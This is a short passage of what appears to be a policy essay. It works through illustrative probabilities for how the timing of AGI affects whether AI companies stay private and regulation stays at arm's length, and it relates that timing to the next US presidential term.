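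Suppose, again for illustration, that if AGI arrives in two years, there is an 85 percent chance that the companies are still private and, if they are, a 30 percent chance that regulation is at arm's length. The forecast would then be about 26 percent likely. If AGI took eight years, both probabilities might be 60 percent, which would make the forecast 36 percent likely. The later date would make the forecast more likely even though it would make private ownership less likely.

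A later date also means that another president would be in office. The Automated Coder could arrive before the November 2028 election, but Metaculus's median date for the first general AI falls almost two years into the next presidential term.
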